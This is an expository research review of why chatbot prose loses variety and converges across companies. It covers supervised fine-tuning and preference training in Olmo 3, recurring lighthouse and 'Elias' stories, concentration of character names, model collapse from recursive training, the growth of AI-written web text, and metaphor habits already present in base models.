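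Nobody can make this division for a metaphor about time, because there is no correct answer to check. The formatting test comes closest to ordinary writing, and most of the loss in that test was real narrowing. But the program checked only whether an answer followed the formatting instructions, so an off-topic answer from the base model could pass, which would make the base model's correct answers look more varied than they were.

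### Why the comparison isn't an experiment on data

Olmo 3's developers started the Instruct line from Think after its SFT, rather than from the base model, and trained it again on the Instruct examples. The line's variety fell to 38% of the base model's after the Think SFT, rose to 62% after the Instruct SFT, and then fell to 39% after DPO and 34% after reinforcement learning. This shows that supervised fine-tuning can restore some of the variety that earlier fine-tuning removed.

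The comparison doesn't show which property of the new examples was responsible. The Instruct examples came from more sources, but they also omitted the reasoning and taught the model to call software tools. To test whether the number of sources matters, researchers would have to vary it while keeping the prompts, the number of examples and the format the same.

The reasoning format may matter more than the researchers allow. When they made the Think models answer without reasoning first, variety recovered on summaries, although they concluded that it never did. Their conclusion is roughly true for most tasks. After SFT, Think kept 30% of the base model's variety on one set of news summaries, but 89% with its reasoning switched off, compared with 80% for Instruct. On summaries of Reddit posts, Think's share rose from 48% to 83%, compared with 76% for Instruct.

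The summaries got worse, so some of the extra variety probably came from errors. Still, for these two tasks, the difference between Think and Instruct after SFT could come from answering directly rather than from having more teachers. The study also covers only one family of fairly small models. Its strongest result for generic prose is that imitation removed more than half of the variety in open-ended answers in both lines, regardless of which chatbots wrote the demonstrations.

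### Imitating varied people

If SFT narrows a model because its demonstrations are narrow, then varied demonstrations should widen it again. The survey experiments by Skobelev and colleagues support this, and their mathematics explains why. They call their measure of repetition, the chance that two answers match, the *collision probability*:

*C*(*p*) = Σ_*y* *p*(*y*)².

Suppose 50% of people compare time to a river, 30% to a thief and 20% to a sculptor. Two people chosen at random use the same metaphor with probability 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. If a model uses the three metaphors in 90%, 5% and 5% of its answers, two of its answers match with probability 0.815, a little more than twice the rate for people.

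SFT reduces the KL divergence from the distribution of the demonstrations, *p*, to that of the model, *q*. The researchers prove that

|*C*(*p*) − *C*(*q*)| ≤ √KL(*p* ‖ *q*).

In the example, the collision probabilities differ by 0.435, and the bound is about 0.72. As training brings the divergence toward zero, the bound also approaches zero, so the model's rate of repetition must approach that of the demonstrations.

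With limited data, a model can err in either direction. Let *b*(*y*) be the average error in the probability of answer *y*, over many repetitions of the training with new samples. The average collision probability of the trained models is then

*C*(*p*) + variance + Σ_*y* *b*(*y*)² + 2 Σ_*y* *p*(*y*)*b*(*y*),

where the variance measures how much the trained models' probabilities differ from one repetition to another. The variance and the squared errors always add repetition. The last term can reduce it, if the models give too little probability to the answers that are most common among people. Small models that the researchers trained from scratch on an artificial language overshot in this way, and were too varied when they had the least data.

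The four chatbots in the survey experiments came within 10% of the human level of repetition after training on about 3,000 examples. Training on fewer examples could increase repetition. One Qwen model started near the human level, then gave matching answers 2.22 times as often as people did on a US survey, and moved back toward the human level as the dataset grew. Before any fine-tuning, both Qwen models wrote more varied solutions to programming problems than people did, and training on human solutions reduced that variety toward the human level.

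These survey questions are multiple choice, which makes them much easier to learn than prose. Three thousand examples can show how often people pick each of five options, but not how often they would use each possible metaphor. The models were also trained on many people's answers to the same question. An ordinary SFT dataset may contain only one answer to a prompt, so the model has to infer the range of good answers from its training on other prompts.

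### Why more demonstrations can reduce variety

In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), Springer, Advani and colleagues found what looks like the opposite result. They asked models for stories beginning "Once upon a time" and had another model label eight features of each story, such as its genre, location and main character's name. In both the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, larger base models wrote more varied stories, but larger post-trained models usually wrote less varied ones.

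When the researchers did the fine-tuning themselves, more SFT examples and a closer fit to them both made the stories less varied. The bound above predicts this if the demonstrations are narrow. A closer fit reduced variety because Springer and colleagues trained on ordinary instruction data, whereas it increased variety for Skobelev and colleagues because they trained on answers from thousands of people. Larger models can fit the data more closely, which would explain why they lose more variety.

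Their remedy tries to take the manner of answering from the demonstrations without taking the choice of subject. If *x* is the prompt, *y* the answer and *z* what the answer is about, they describe the distribution of the demonstrations as

*P*\*(*y* | *x*) = Σ_*z* *R*\*(*z* | *x*) *Q*\*(*y* | *x*, *z*).

Here *R*\* is the choice of subject and *Q*\* is the way of writing about it. Ordinary SFT copies both. The new method keeps *Q*\* but replaces *R*\* with *R*, the wider range of subjects the model learned in pretraining.

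To do this, the researchers put short notes before each pretraining document, giving its topic, field, main action and the people in it. During SFT, each answer also comes with notes, but the model isn't trained to predict them, so its choice of notes should stay close to what it learned in pretraining. The finished model writes notes and then an answer that fits them. Asked for a metaphor, it might write a note about theft, then a polished sentence about time as a thief.

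For stories, a model with 2.5 billion parameters recovered about 85% of the variety that ordinary SFT had removed. The method requires changes to pretraining, so a developer can't simply apply it to an existing chatbot. It also preserves the base model's preferences, so if the base model chooses the river 60% of the time, the finished model should too.

### Varied answers and good ones

Training on the range of human answers can have side effects. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on questions from the game show *Family Feud* and about 100 people's answers to each. Asked to name something to read besides books, for example, 49 people said magazines and 43 said newspapers.

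On new questions, the model's answers moved somewhat closer to people's. The total variation distance between the two, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common, fell by 0.07, to 0.67. But the model lost its creative abilities on other tasks, possibly because it had copied the shortness of its example answers along with the feature its developer wanted.

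More variety doesn't guarantee better writing either. Every's *I Tried the AI Model Built to Fix AI Writing* (2026) reviews a model from a new lab that blames training for the sameness of chatbot prose. The reviewer found the model's writing less predictable but not necessarily better. This is one person's judgment, but it fits the finding that the judging model rarely preferred the base models' stories, even though they were varied.

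None of these studies compares demonstrations by contractors with demonstrations by chatbots. A fair comparison would train copies of one base model on answers to the same prompts from three sources: contractors with a shared brief, contractors without one, and a single chatbot. There would be several answers to each prompt from each source, with a different contractor writing each human answer. If training on answers written without a shared brief produced a more varied model than training on answers written with one, the brief would be part of the cause. If both sets of human answers produced much more varied models than the chatbot's answers did, the main cause would be the switch to model-written text.

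Demonstrations could also explain why different companies' models converge, which reward maximization alone can't. Contractors at two companies might write alike because they had similar instructions, but if both companies trained on answers from the same model, their chatbots would share its common phrases, formats and usual answers. Nobody outside the companies knows how much the leading commercial chatbots are trained on one another's answers. But Olmo 3's training data are public, so researchers can search them for a particular story that the finished model repeatedly produces.

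## The lighthouse keeper named Elias and recycled model text

Chatbots asked only to "write a story" often write one about a lighthouse. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, sent five versions of this request, 1,000 times each, to Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model. A lighthouse appeared in 51.2% of the 20,000 stories, and 88.3% contained at least one of 11 "core" words. These were the names Elias, Mara and Elara, the occupations keeper, clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor, and the word "lighthouse".

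The details vary. In one story by Gemini, Elias has kept an obsidian lighthouse for forty years, and its lamp is a piece of captured nebula that signals to the stars.

The 88.3% figure partly reflects how the researchers chose the words. After collecting the stories, they picked the most common words and kept only those that at least half of the models used. The count of lighthouses doesn't have this problem. Of 272,600 human stories from r/WritingPrompts, only 235, or 0.09%, mention a lighthouse. The comparison is imperfect because those writers were answering specific prompts, and nobody has asked thousands of people simply to write a story. Still, the models' rate is nearly 600 times as high, and the prompts alone are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

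### One setting, several names

The setting is roughly the same across models but the names differ, although Hamilton and Mimno report little difference between the models. Gemini's hero is usually Elias, GPT's is Mara and Olmo's is Elara, and each name is at least ten times as common in that model's stories as in any other model's. Claude hardly uses any of the three, but it gave 56% of its stories the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

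Poems show a similar mixture of shared and family-specific word choices. Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, collected 1.1 million poems from 16 open models. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. But Google's Gemma 3 models used "plea" in 26% to 53% of their poems, while no other model used it in more than 2%.

So models from different developers converge on the lighthouse theme but differ in details such as the keeper's name. If they had all learned the theme from the same stories, we might expect them to share the name too. Either models pick up settings from the common source more reliably than names, or each company's later training changes which name its model uses most often.

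### Tracing the words through Olmo 3

Olmo 3 is the only one of the four models whose training data outsiders can search. Hamilton and Mimno trained a classifier to find fiction in that data, then counted the core words in that fiction and in 2,700 novels published between 2007 and 2021. The table gives uses per million words.

| Word | Published novels | Pretraining fiction | Post-training fiction | Olmo 3's stories | All four models' stories |
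|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 893 | 2,428 |
| Mara | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 | 85 | 5,200 |
| Elara | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 | 6,626 | 1,221 |
| keeper | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 | 714 | 1,495 |
| lighthouse | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 1,959 | 3,005 |

"Elias" appears about 900 times as often in the four models' output as in the novels. Neither published fiction nor the pretraining data comes close to explaining this difference. The post-training data is a more likely source of the names, since "Elias" is 13 times as common in its stories as in pretraining fiction, and "Elara" is 90 times as common.

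The post-training stories are unlikely to explain the lighthouse, which is the feature the four models share most. The word is only about twice as common in post-training fiction as in pretraining fiction, yet Olmo uses it 194 times as often as its post-training stories do. The trace therefore explains the lighthouse less well than it explains the other features.

The researchers found 78,958 stories in the post-training data and counted how many contained a core word at each stage.

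| Stage | Stories | Stories with a core word | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 68,674 | 2,092 | 3.0% |
| DPO | 6,876 | 548 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 370 | 10.9% |

They give the total as 3,053 stories, or 3.8%, although the three stages add up to 3,010.

The rising percentages are weak evidence that the later stages taught Olmo about Elias. About 70% of the core stories are in the SFT data. The DPO count includes only the chosen answers. If the rejected answers mention lighthouses just as often, that stage doesn't train the model to write about them more.

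In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers instead of imitating the ones in the dataset. The published rates imply that about 337 of the 370 core stories at this stage come from a set of tasks with several formatting constraints. According to *Olmo 3*, the reward for such tasks depends only on whether the answer meets every constraint, so mentioning a lighthouse does not itself increase the reward.

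That set of tasks has one of the highest rates of core words, at 20.4%. The rate is 22.8% for stories from WildGuardMix, a collection of safety prompts, but there are only 101 of them. It is 13.8% for 341 stories from UltraFeedback. The 59,276 stories based on WildChat have a rate of only 2.6%, but there are so many that they account for more than half of all the core stories.

Models wrote most of this text. The Think line's two SFT teachers were DeepSeek R1, which answered the prompts from WildChat and WildGuardMix, and QwQ-32B, which answered the prompts with precise instructions. Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen answers for DPO, including those to UltraFeedback prompts. The developers filtered out SFT answers that mentioned other model developers, but none of the filters they list for that stage would catch a character who recurs in hundreds of stories.

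### How 3.8% of the stories could become the default

The puzzle may be smaller than it looks, because 3.8% is an average over every kind of request. In a hypothetical set of 100 training stories, 95 use characters the user chose, perhaps from a cartoon. The other five answer requests that just ask for a story, and four of them feature a lighthouse. The overall rate is 4%, but a model that imitates this data perfectly will put a lighthouse in 80% of its answers to "write a story".

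The data contain many requests with fixed characters. Hamilton and Mimno found that fan fiction about Japanese media, video games and American cartoons was among the main topics. While preparing chat prompts for reinforcement learning, Olmo 3's developers found that a character called Natsuki appeared 1,284 times in a set of 57,819 prompts, and Monika 1,243 times. Apart from the top six, no character appeared more than 60 times, so users were probably not asking for Elias. The developers then capped each character at 10 mentions in the WildChat prompts.

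Nobody has reported how often the core words appear in answers to open requests alone. If they are already common there, plain imitation explains Olmo's stories, but if they are rare, a later stage must have amplified them.

Even a weak preference could produce this amplification. Suppose a model begins by using a core word in 3.8% of its stories and ends at 88.3%, the average for the four models. Its odds of using one have risen about 190-fold. By the ratio formula, this takes a reward gap of β ln 190, which is 0.52 at β = 0.1. A judge who preferred the story with the core word in 63% of comparisons would produce that gap. At β = 0.05, a 57% preference rate would be enough.

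Hamilton and Mimno instead guess that training may teach a model to avoid copyrighted characters and adult material, which appear in many of the post-training stories. A gentle story about a lighthouse keeper would be one of the safer examples left. This could explain why the models' stories are so wholesome, but a story about a baker would be just as safe, and the word "baker" is far less common in them.

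The trace only finds matching text, so it can't show that these stories cause the habit. To show that, researchers would have to remove the stories, retrain Olmo and count how often lighthouses appear in its new stories. An easier test would be to request stories from the public versions of Olmo 3 saved after each training stage.

D K and Hatzel ran a similar test on the Instruct line, but measured the similarity of plots instead of counting lighthouses. They took one story as a reference and checked which of two others was closer to it. When one of the two came from the same source as the reference, that story was closer 62.6% of the time for Olmo after SFT, the lowest figure of any model they tested. The figure was 80% to 90% for most models from other developers and 30.8% for people. The versions of Olmo after DPO and reinforcement learning were more repetitive, so these later stages did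 narrow the plots somewhat.

### Banning Elias

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) suggests that recycled stories are only part of the explanation. It draws on 44,782 stories from 20 models in English, Spanish, French and German. Each story had to include five given objects in a fixed order. Even so, a model's most common name typically accounted for more than a fifth of its named characters. The chance that two characters from the same model shared a name averaged 7.3%.

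Popularity alone doesn't explain these names. In French, the models named 16.6% of their characters Leo, a name given in 0.7% of births in the civil registry. In the other three languages, none of the models' five most common names were among the registry's top five.

The researchers then gave each model a list of its 20 most common names and told it not to use them. The chance of a shared name fell to about 1.6%, but the models began repeating other names. Gemma 3 27B used Hemlock 44 times. Llama 3.3 70B, which had rarely named its characters before, used Zorvath 78 times and Zephyrine 73 times. In English, the share of characters with names found in the registry fell from 52% to 20%. Just asking the models to avoid clichéd names didn't help.

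When a prompt forbade the name Elias, the model often settled on another favorite. If a few thousand recycled stories about Elias were the only cause, the ban should have left the model with a normal range of names. The stories may explain why the favorite is Elias, while something else, such as narrow demonstrations or reward maximization, explains why the model has a favorite at all. This evidence is indirect, because banning a name in a prompt isn't the same as removing the stories from the training data.

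The models can produce other names when prompted differently. Mozo Quesada and colleagues had them write each story with blanks for the names, then propose five sets of names with probabilities, as in verbalized sampling. A program rejected names that the model had already overused. The chance of a shared name fell to 0.4%, and most of the improvement remained without the rejection step.

### Text that developers generate on purpose

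Developers may either generate recycled text deliberately to train new models, as they did for Olmo 3, or collect it by accident when they gather pretraining text from the web.

Deliberate training on model-generated text may well explain why different developers' models converge. Hamilton told 404 Media that model development resembles "a big family tree", because developers generate much of their training data with models, including other companies' models.

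Olmo 3 shows some signs of such inheritance. Its most common name, Elara, is also the most common in two Qwen models that Mozo Quesada and colleagues tested. Models from the Qwen team generated many of Olmo's SFT answers and its chosen DPO answers, and Qwen3 32B scored Olmo's answers to open-ended requests during reinforcement learning. The Qwen models in the names study are newer than those that generated Olmo's data, so the match is only suggestive.

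A single teacher model can spread a habit quickly. Human contractors might describe a hundred different settings, but a model that often writes about lighthouses can put them in every dataset developers generate with it. In the comparison of Olmo 3's training lines, SFT on answers from just two teacher models removed most of the base model's variety.

For the commercial models, though, it is mostly a guess which ones learned from which. Hamilton and Mimno think all current models were probably trained on preference data like Olmo's, but they could check only Olmo. Claude, Gemini and GPT may have learned to write about lighthouses from one another's output, from common public datasets or from similar human text. Copying between models also can't explain where the habit began, because even if Olmo learned about Elias from DeepSeek or Qwen, some earlier model must have started writing about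 him without learning it from another chatbot.

### How a model can forget rare items

The accidental route raises a different concern, *model collapse*, which is the loss of rare content when developers repeatedly train models on text written by earlier models. Sampling alone can cause it, even without any bias.

Suppose 1% of human stories take place in a submarine. A model learns this frequency exactly and writes 100 stories. The chance that none of them features a submarine is

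0.99^100 ≈ 0.37.

If the next model learns only from those 100 stories and copies their frequencies exactly, it will never write about submarines, and neither will its successors. A setting with a 10% share is much less likely to disappear in one generation, because the chance of missing it in 100 stories is about 1 in 38,000. But its share still drifts from one generation to the next, and once it reaches zero it stays there. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that the time a word takes to disappear is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original text.

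Real models are less limited than the example, since they can combine words in ways that don't appear in their training data. The example still shows why rare ideas disappear first.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, prove that a single item eventually takes over in this idealized process. Each item's chance of taking over equals its original share. If 60% of people's comparisons for time are to a river, the river takes over in 60% of such chains. Two companies whose models each learned only from their own output would both end with the river just 36% of the time. Model collapse therefore explains the loss of variety better than it explains convergence between companies, unless the companies draw on the same pool of text.

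To test the idea on language, the researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small Meta model, on Wikipedia articles. Each model then wrote continuations of the articles, which became the training data for the next model. When the researchers kept none of the original text in the training data, later models predicted real articles less well. These models wrote more of what the first model would have found likely, but also some strange text that it would never have written. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the fifth generation continued with text about translation into more than 100 languages.

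When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each generation, performance declined only slightly. They generated the text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations and so probably removed rare content faster than ordinary sampling would.

### Keeping the original text

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, object that developers keep their old data, so new text adds to the human text already on the web. They trained small language models on short children's stories, had each model write a new dataset of the same size, and trained the next model from scratch. Error on the original kind of story rose with each generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old ones.

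They also prove a version of this for a simple linear model. If each generation's data replace the last, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. If the data accumulate, generation *i* adds at most 1/*i*² as much, and the sum

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

In the submarine example, if the original 100 stories stay in the training data alongside 100 new ones without a submarine, the setting's share falls from 1% to 0.5% but can still recover. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, a 2026 survey, describes collapse as inevitable only when training uses no real data.

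The reply is convincing about total collapse but less reassuring about variety. Gerstgrasser and colleagues consider collapse avoided if error stays bounded. In their experiment with pictures of faces, accumulating the data preserved broad differences such as gender, but the later models no longer seemed to generate glasses and other accessories. A chatbot could lose its unusual metaphors in the same way and still do well on average. The "original" children's stories in the language experiment came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so even the first generation of models was trained on chatbot prose.

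Both studies use models far smaller than commercial chatbots, and neither closely imitates the web, where many developers' models add text at once. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) notes that research on the long-term effects of such training is limited.

### How much of the web chatbots have written

The amount of chatbot text on the web is growing quickly. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examined 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use for pretraining. It estimates that by August 2026, 24% of pages contained text that a model had written or edited, compared with almost none before 2022. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

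Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) report a lower figure in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*. They found signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages in July 2026, and on more than a third of those published since ChatGPT's release. The two teams used the same archive and had one detector in common, but Visokay and colleagues corrected for its errors and excluded very short pages. Both studies find a steep rise, though the exact level is uncertain. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) reports an estimate by the firm Graphite that AI and human writers had produced roughly equal numbers of new articles since late 2024.

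This text has the chatbots' style. Bestvater and colleagues found that on pages published after ChatGPT's release, em dashes became about twice as common between 2023 and 2026, and constructions like "it's not just X, it's Y" nearly three times as common. Elias has spread too, and 404 Media's *Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Lighthouse Keeper 'Elias Thorne'* describes a character of that name in self-published books on Amazon, on YouTube and on fake news sites.

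Developers can avoid some of this text by favoring well-connected sites. Visokay and colleagues found it on 27.5% of pages from the least connected sites, which include small businesses and personal pages, and on 11.6% of pages from the most connected. But the least connected sites may also hold much of the unusual human writing needed to keep a model's output varied.

### Which came first?

Chatbots were writing generic prose before the web filled up with their text. If scraped chatbot text had caused the problem, the first chatbots should have written normally and only their successors should have become generic. But OpenAI's text-davinci-002 was already repeating whole sentences in 2022. Matthews and Hamilton date the first studies of such stereotyped text to shortly after developers introduced instruction tuning that year. ChatGPT-3.5 overused "delves" before many people had published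 anything written with it.

Those models learned from a web written by people. Shumailov and colleagues note that GPT-3 and similar models trained mostly on human text. In 2021 and 2022, the detector that Bestvater and colleagues used flagged only about 1% of .com pages, and most of those were probably false alarms. The figure was still under 4% in the first half of 2024. Scraped chatbot text therefore can't be the original cause of the lost variety or shared style.

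The timing test is less conclusive for text that developers generate on purpose, because text-davinci-002 was trained partly on top-rated answers from earlier models. It also doesn't rule out scraped text as the source of newer habits. Google searches for "Elias Thorne" began only in late 2025, so the name will appear in the pretraining data of models trained from now on, but it could hardly have appeared in the data of earlier ones. But the models that first wrote generic prose had no such supply of chatbot text on the web to learn from, so they must have acquired the habit in post-training or from human writing.

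## "Time is a river": habits already present in the base model

People compared time to a river long before chatbots existed, so the comparison must appear many times in pretraining text. Fortier, Chen and West argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that models pick up such favorites in pretraining and that post-training reveals and strengthens them. A difficulty for this latent-habit explanation is that base models usually seem varied, so something must keep any such habits from showing. SFT removed more than half of the Olmo 3 base model's variety on open-ended requests.

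### Alike from the first stage

Fortier and colleagues took the 100 open-ended requests from the Hivemind study and sampled 50 answers to each from four open models after every stage of post-training. The table gives the average cosine similarity between answers to the same request.

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After RL with verifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
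| Olmo 3 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tülu 3.1 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

The Olmo models' answers were nearly as alike after SFT as they ever became. The Tülu results are less clear. The smaller Tülu model scored 0.706 after SFT, about the same as Schaeffer and colleagues' baseline for answers that express different ideas. If the two measurements are comparable, that score is weak evidence of sameness, and much of the convergence happened during DPO.

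The requests that drew the most uniform answers after one training stage also did so after the next. The rank correlations between consecutive stages ran from 0.870 to 0.994, where 1 means an identical order. Fortier and colleagues conclude that the later stages don't determine which requests get uniform answers. But a request for a metaphor allows less variety than a request for a story, so the order might stay the same whatever makes the answers uniform.

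This comparison begins after SFT, so it can't show whether SFT created the sameness or revealed it. The team did its own fine-tuning to find out.

### Thirty metaphors and a sandwich

They trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 examples from LIMA, a small instruction dataset that contains no requests for metaphors. They added 30 metaphors in the form "[topic] is a [image]", avoiding the five topics they planned to test (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) and any image that might influence the result.

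Across 100 answers per topic, the model most often compared time to a river, nostalgia to a photograph, doubt to a shadow and language to a map. Its metaphors for hope varied more. In a second version of the experiment, which updated all the model's weights instead of a small added set, 57% of the answers about time used a river and 79% of those about nostalgia used a photograph. The 30 examples had taught only a format, so these preferences probably came from pretraining.

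Next they added one example for each topic, pairing a metaphor with the exact request used in the test. When the example used the model's most common image, that image rose to between 48% and 92% of answers. When it used the sixth most common, such as a thief for time, the image reached only 1% to 12%. Examples with food images, such as "Time is a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon", did not lead the model to use those images. The paper concludes that SFT can amplify convergence but can't introduce it.

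That is too strong, because five to seven copies of the sandwich metaphor were enough to teach it. All these results might follow from a simple rule that each added example multiplies the odds of its image by a fixed factor. In the version that updated all the weights, one river example raised the river from 57% to 90%, which multiplies its odds by about 6.8. The same factor would raise an image from 1% to about 6%, but it would raise one from 0.01% to only 0.07%, which is too rare to show up in most samples of 100. Five copies would multiply the odds by about 14,000 and raise an image from 0.01% to nearly 60%. Real training won't follow this rule exactly, but the rule suggests that the sandwich differs from the river only in how rare it was at the start.

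Real SFT datasets can easily contain such repetition. Olmo 3's, for example, repeated the stock elements of the Elias stories. Post-training also seems to have introduced the habit of using the name Elara, which is rare in pretraining fiction.

After training on the food examples with all the weights updated, none of the sampled answers used the food images, but the old favorites still became less common, which the paper does not discuss. The river image fell from 57% to 39% and the photograph from 79% to 32%. Chance differences between training runs might explain some of this. If the effect is real, an odd demonstration can make a model's answers more varied even when the model never copies it. That would be evidence against the paper's suggestion that more varied SFT data might not directly solve the problem.

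### "Sure! Happy to help."

The most direct test used base models with no fine-tuning. A base model can't follow a request, so Fortier and colleagues wrote openings for it to continue. After "Here is a metaphor about time: Time is", the continuations compared time to things as varied as a rubber band and a worm. For nostalgia, one continuation was "the smell of vanilla when you enter the kitchen of a grandmother".

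They then put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same opening. The table shows each base model's most common image and its share of 100 answers.

| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% |
| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% |
| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% |
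| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% |

The contrast with plain completion is probably somewhat exaggerated. Plain completions often departed from the expected format, so the program that extracted the images sometimes found none. The sampling method also dropped the least likely words, and keeping them lowered the favorite image's average share in the fine-tuned models from 39% to 30%. Still, a few cheerful words made Llama's base model choose the river more often than the fine-tuned version did, with no change to its weights, which is the best evidence that the habit exists before post-training.

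The metaphors varied with the examples in the opening. When the opening gave three well-known metaphors, 82% of the metaphors for time used a river and 17% used a thief. When it gave three less conventional ones, about a library, a garden and a kettle, 27% used a river, 2% used a thief, and the rest were spread over 26 other images. Examples about nature led to images of mist, seeds and fog.

The metaphor a base model writes most often therefore depends on the kind of text it is continuing. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers a general explanation, in which a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, "Sure! Happy to help." makes the text look like an assistant's reply, and the base model writes the river metaphor because it predicts that an assistant would.

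Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, found the reverse effect in small post-trained models. Without the formatting that marks speakers' turns, the models' statements about themselves largely reverted to those of their base models.

Post-training also affects which image a model favors. Llama's base and fine-tuned versions favor the same images for time and doubt, but for the other topics a photograph replaced the time machine, a map replaced the bridge and a compass replaced the light. Olmo 3's base model favored the thief, but the sample answers printed for its SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning versions all use a river. Pretraining seems to supply a short list of likely images that later training selects from.

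Habits already present in base models would explain part of the convergence between companies. All three base models, though from different developers, tended to compare doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge. Qwen's lighthouse is also suggestive, since Olmo 3's post-training stories didn't explain why chatbots write about lighthouses so often. But the base models were split between comparing time to a river and to a thief, whereas newer commercial chatbots mostly used the river. Something after pretraining must have brought those chatbots closer together, unless their own base models already agreed.

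### Why word counts don't predict the favorite

Fortier and colleagues report that frequency in the pretraining text alone did not predict the favorites, though they give no figures and don't explain why. This suggests that the river is not a favorite just because "river" is a common word.

A likely reason is that a language model learns how probable a word is in a particular context. For this request, the relevant quantity is

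P("river" | "Time is a", the kind of text),

and the overall frequency of "river" says little about it. Imagine a collection of text in which "house" appears a million times and "thief" 20,000 times. If "thief" follows "time is a" 400 times and "house" does so twice, a model should prefer the thief by 200 to 1, although "house" is 50 times as common.

Counting whole phrases would help, but it might still fail. "Time is money" is a familiar phrase, yet it doesn't fit the format "time is a". Expressions such as "the flow of time" may make a river more likely without containing the word "river". The kind of text matters too. The river's share was 82% after one of the lists of example metaphors and 27% after another. A count over the whole collection mixes poems, forum posts and advice columns, so we can't use it to predict what a model will write when the context calls for a helpful reply.

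### What the base models had already read

The latent-habit explanation holds only if base models learned their metaphors from people, but recent base models may have learned some from chatbots. Olmo 3 is the clearest case. According to *Olmo 3*, the model's developers followed the main stage of pretraining with another on 100 billion selected tokens. These included 1.1 billion tokens of the Tülu 3 SFT data, 5 billion from Flan, an older instruction collection, and reasoning written by Gemini and other models. The developers wanted to prepare the model for post-training.

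They also ranked web pages with a classifier trained partly on chatbot conversations as examples of good text. Pages written by people that resemble chatbot answers may therefore have been more likely to enter the pretraining data.

When Olmo 3's base model continues "Sure! Happy to help.", it may be imitating demonstrations from its training data. Fortier and colleagues suspect something similar of Qwen3, which needed less prompting to converge. Their fine-tuning experiment has a related weakness, because Claude wrote the 30 example metaphors. Those examples didn't mention time, but their style may have led Llama to write like a chatbot.

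Older models would provide a cleaner test. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that recent base models such as Llama may have been trained on other models' output, and treats OpenAI's davinci-002 as relatively free of it. Šekrst used Pythia, a family of models trained on text collected before chatbot transcripts became common. If Pythia also produced river and thief metaphors after "Sure! Happy to help.", they would almost certainly come from human writing.

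However, a model doesn't pick up every habit from chatbot text in its pretraining data. The pretraining data for OLMo 2 included chatbot transcripts, yet Šekrst found that first-person AI language became the default only with SFT.

The metaphor experiments are also narrow, covering five topics and base models with at most 8 billion parameters. Metaphors for time are older and more standardized than most things people ask a chatbot to write. The team saw similar patterns in other tasks, such as naming a sorting algorithm, but published detailed results only for metaphors.

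### Random numbers and poems about coffee

An earlier conclusion of West's seems to conflict with the latent-habit explanation. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared Llama 3.1's base model with four post-trained versions, at 8 and 70 billion parameters, and argued that post-training erodes abilities the base model had.

When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the base model chose far more evenly than its post-trained versions, which all strongly favored 7. But 7 was also the base model's most common answer, so post-training had strengthened a slight preference, much as the latent-habit explanation predicts. People also tend to choose 7 when asked for a random number. The pattern isn't universal, since text-davinci-002 favored a different number from its base model.

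Longer sequences showed a different bias. When ten numbers are drawn at random from these eleven, the most likely number of repeats is three, and the base model also produced three most often. Every post-trained version most often produced no repeats, which would happen by chance in only about one in 650 sequences. In this case, post-training seems to have added a habit of avoiding repeats that the base model lacked.

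Predictability hurt the models' results in rock-paper-scissors when West and Potts had them play against a program that could see the probability of each move. The percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost was −15 for the 70-billion-parameter base model, −21 for the version trained only with SFT, and −50 for Meta's own chat version.

They also held small poetry contests on four topics, with five poems from each of three models. Human judges found a base-model poem the most original in all four contests, but never the most pleasant. One base-model poem about coffee described caffeine dancing through the writer's receptors. Judges' overall preferences correlated with pleasantness at 0.34 and with originality at −0.08 (average rank correlations). Raters with these preferences would give a developer little reason to keep the original poems.

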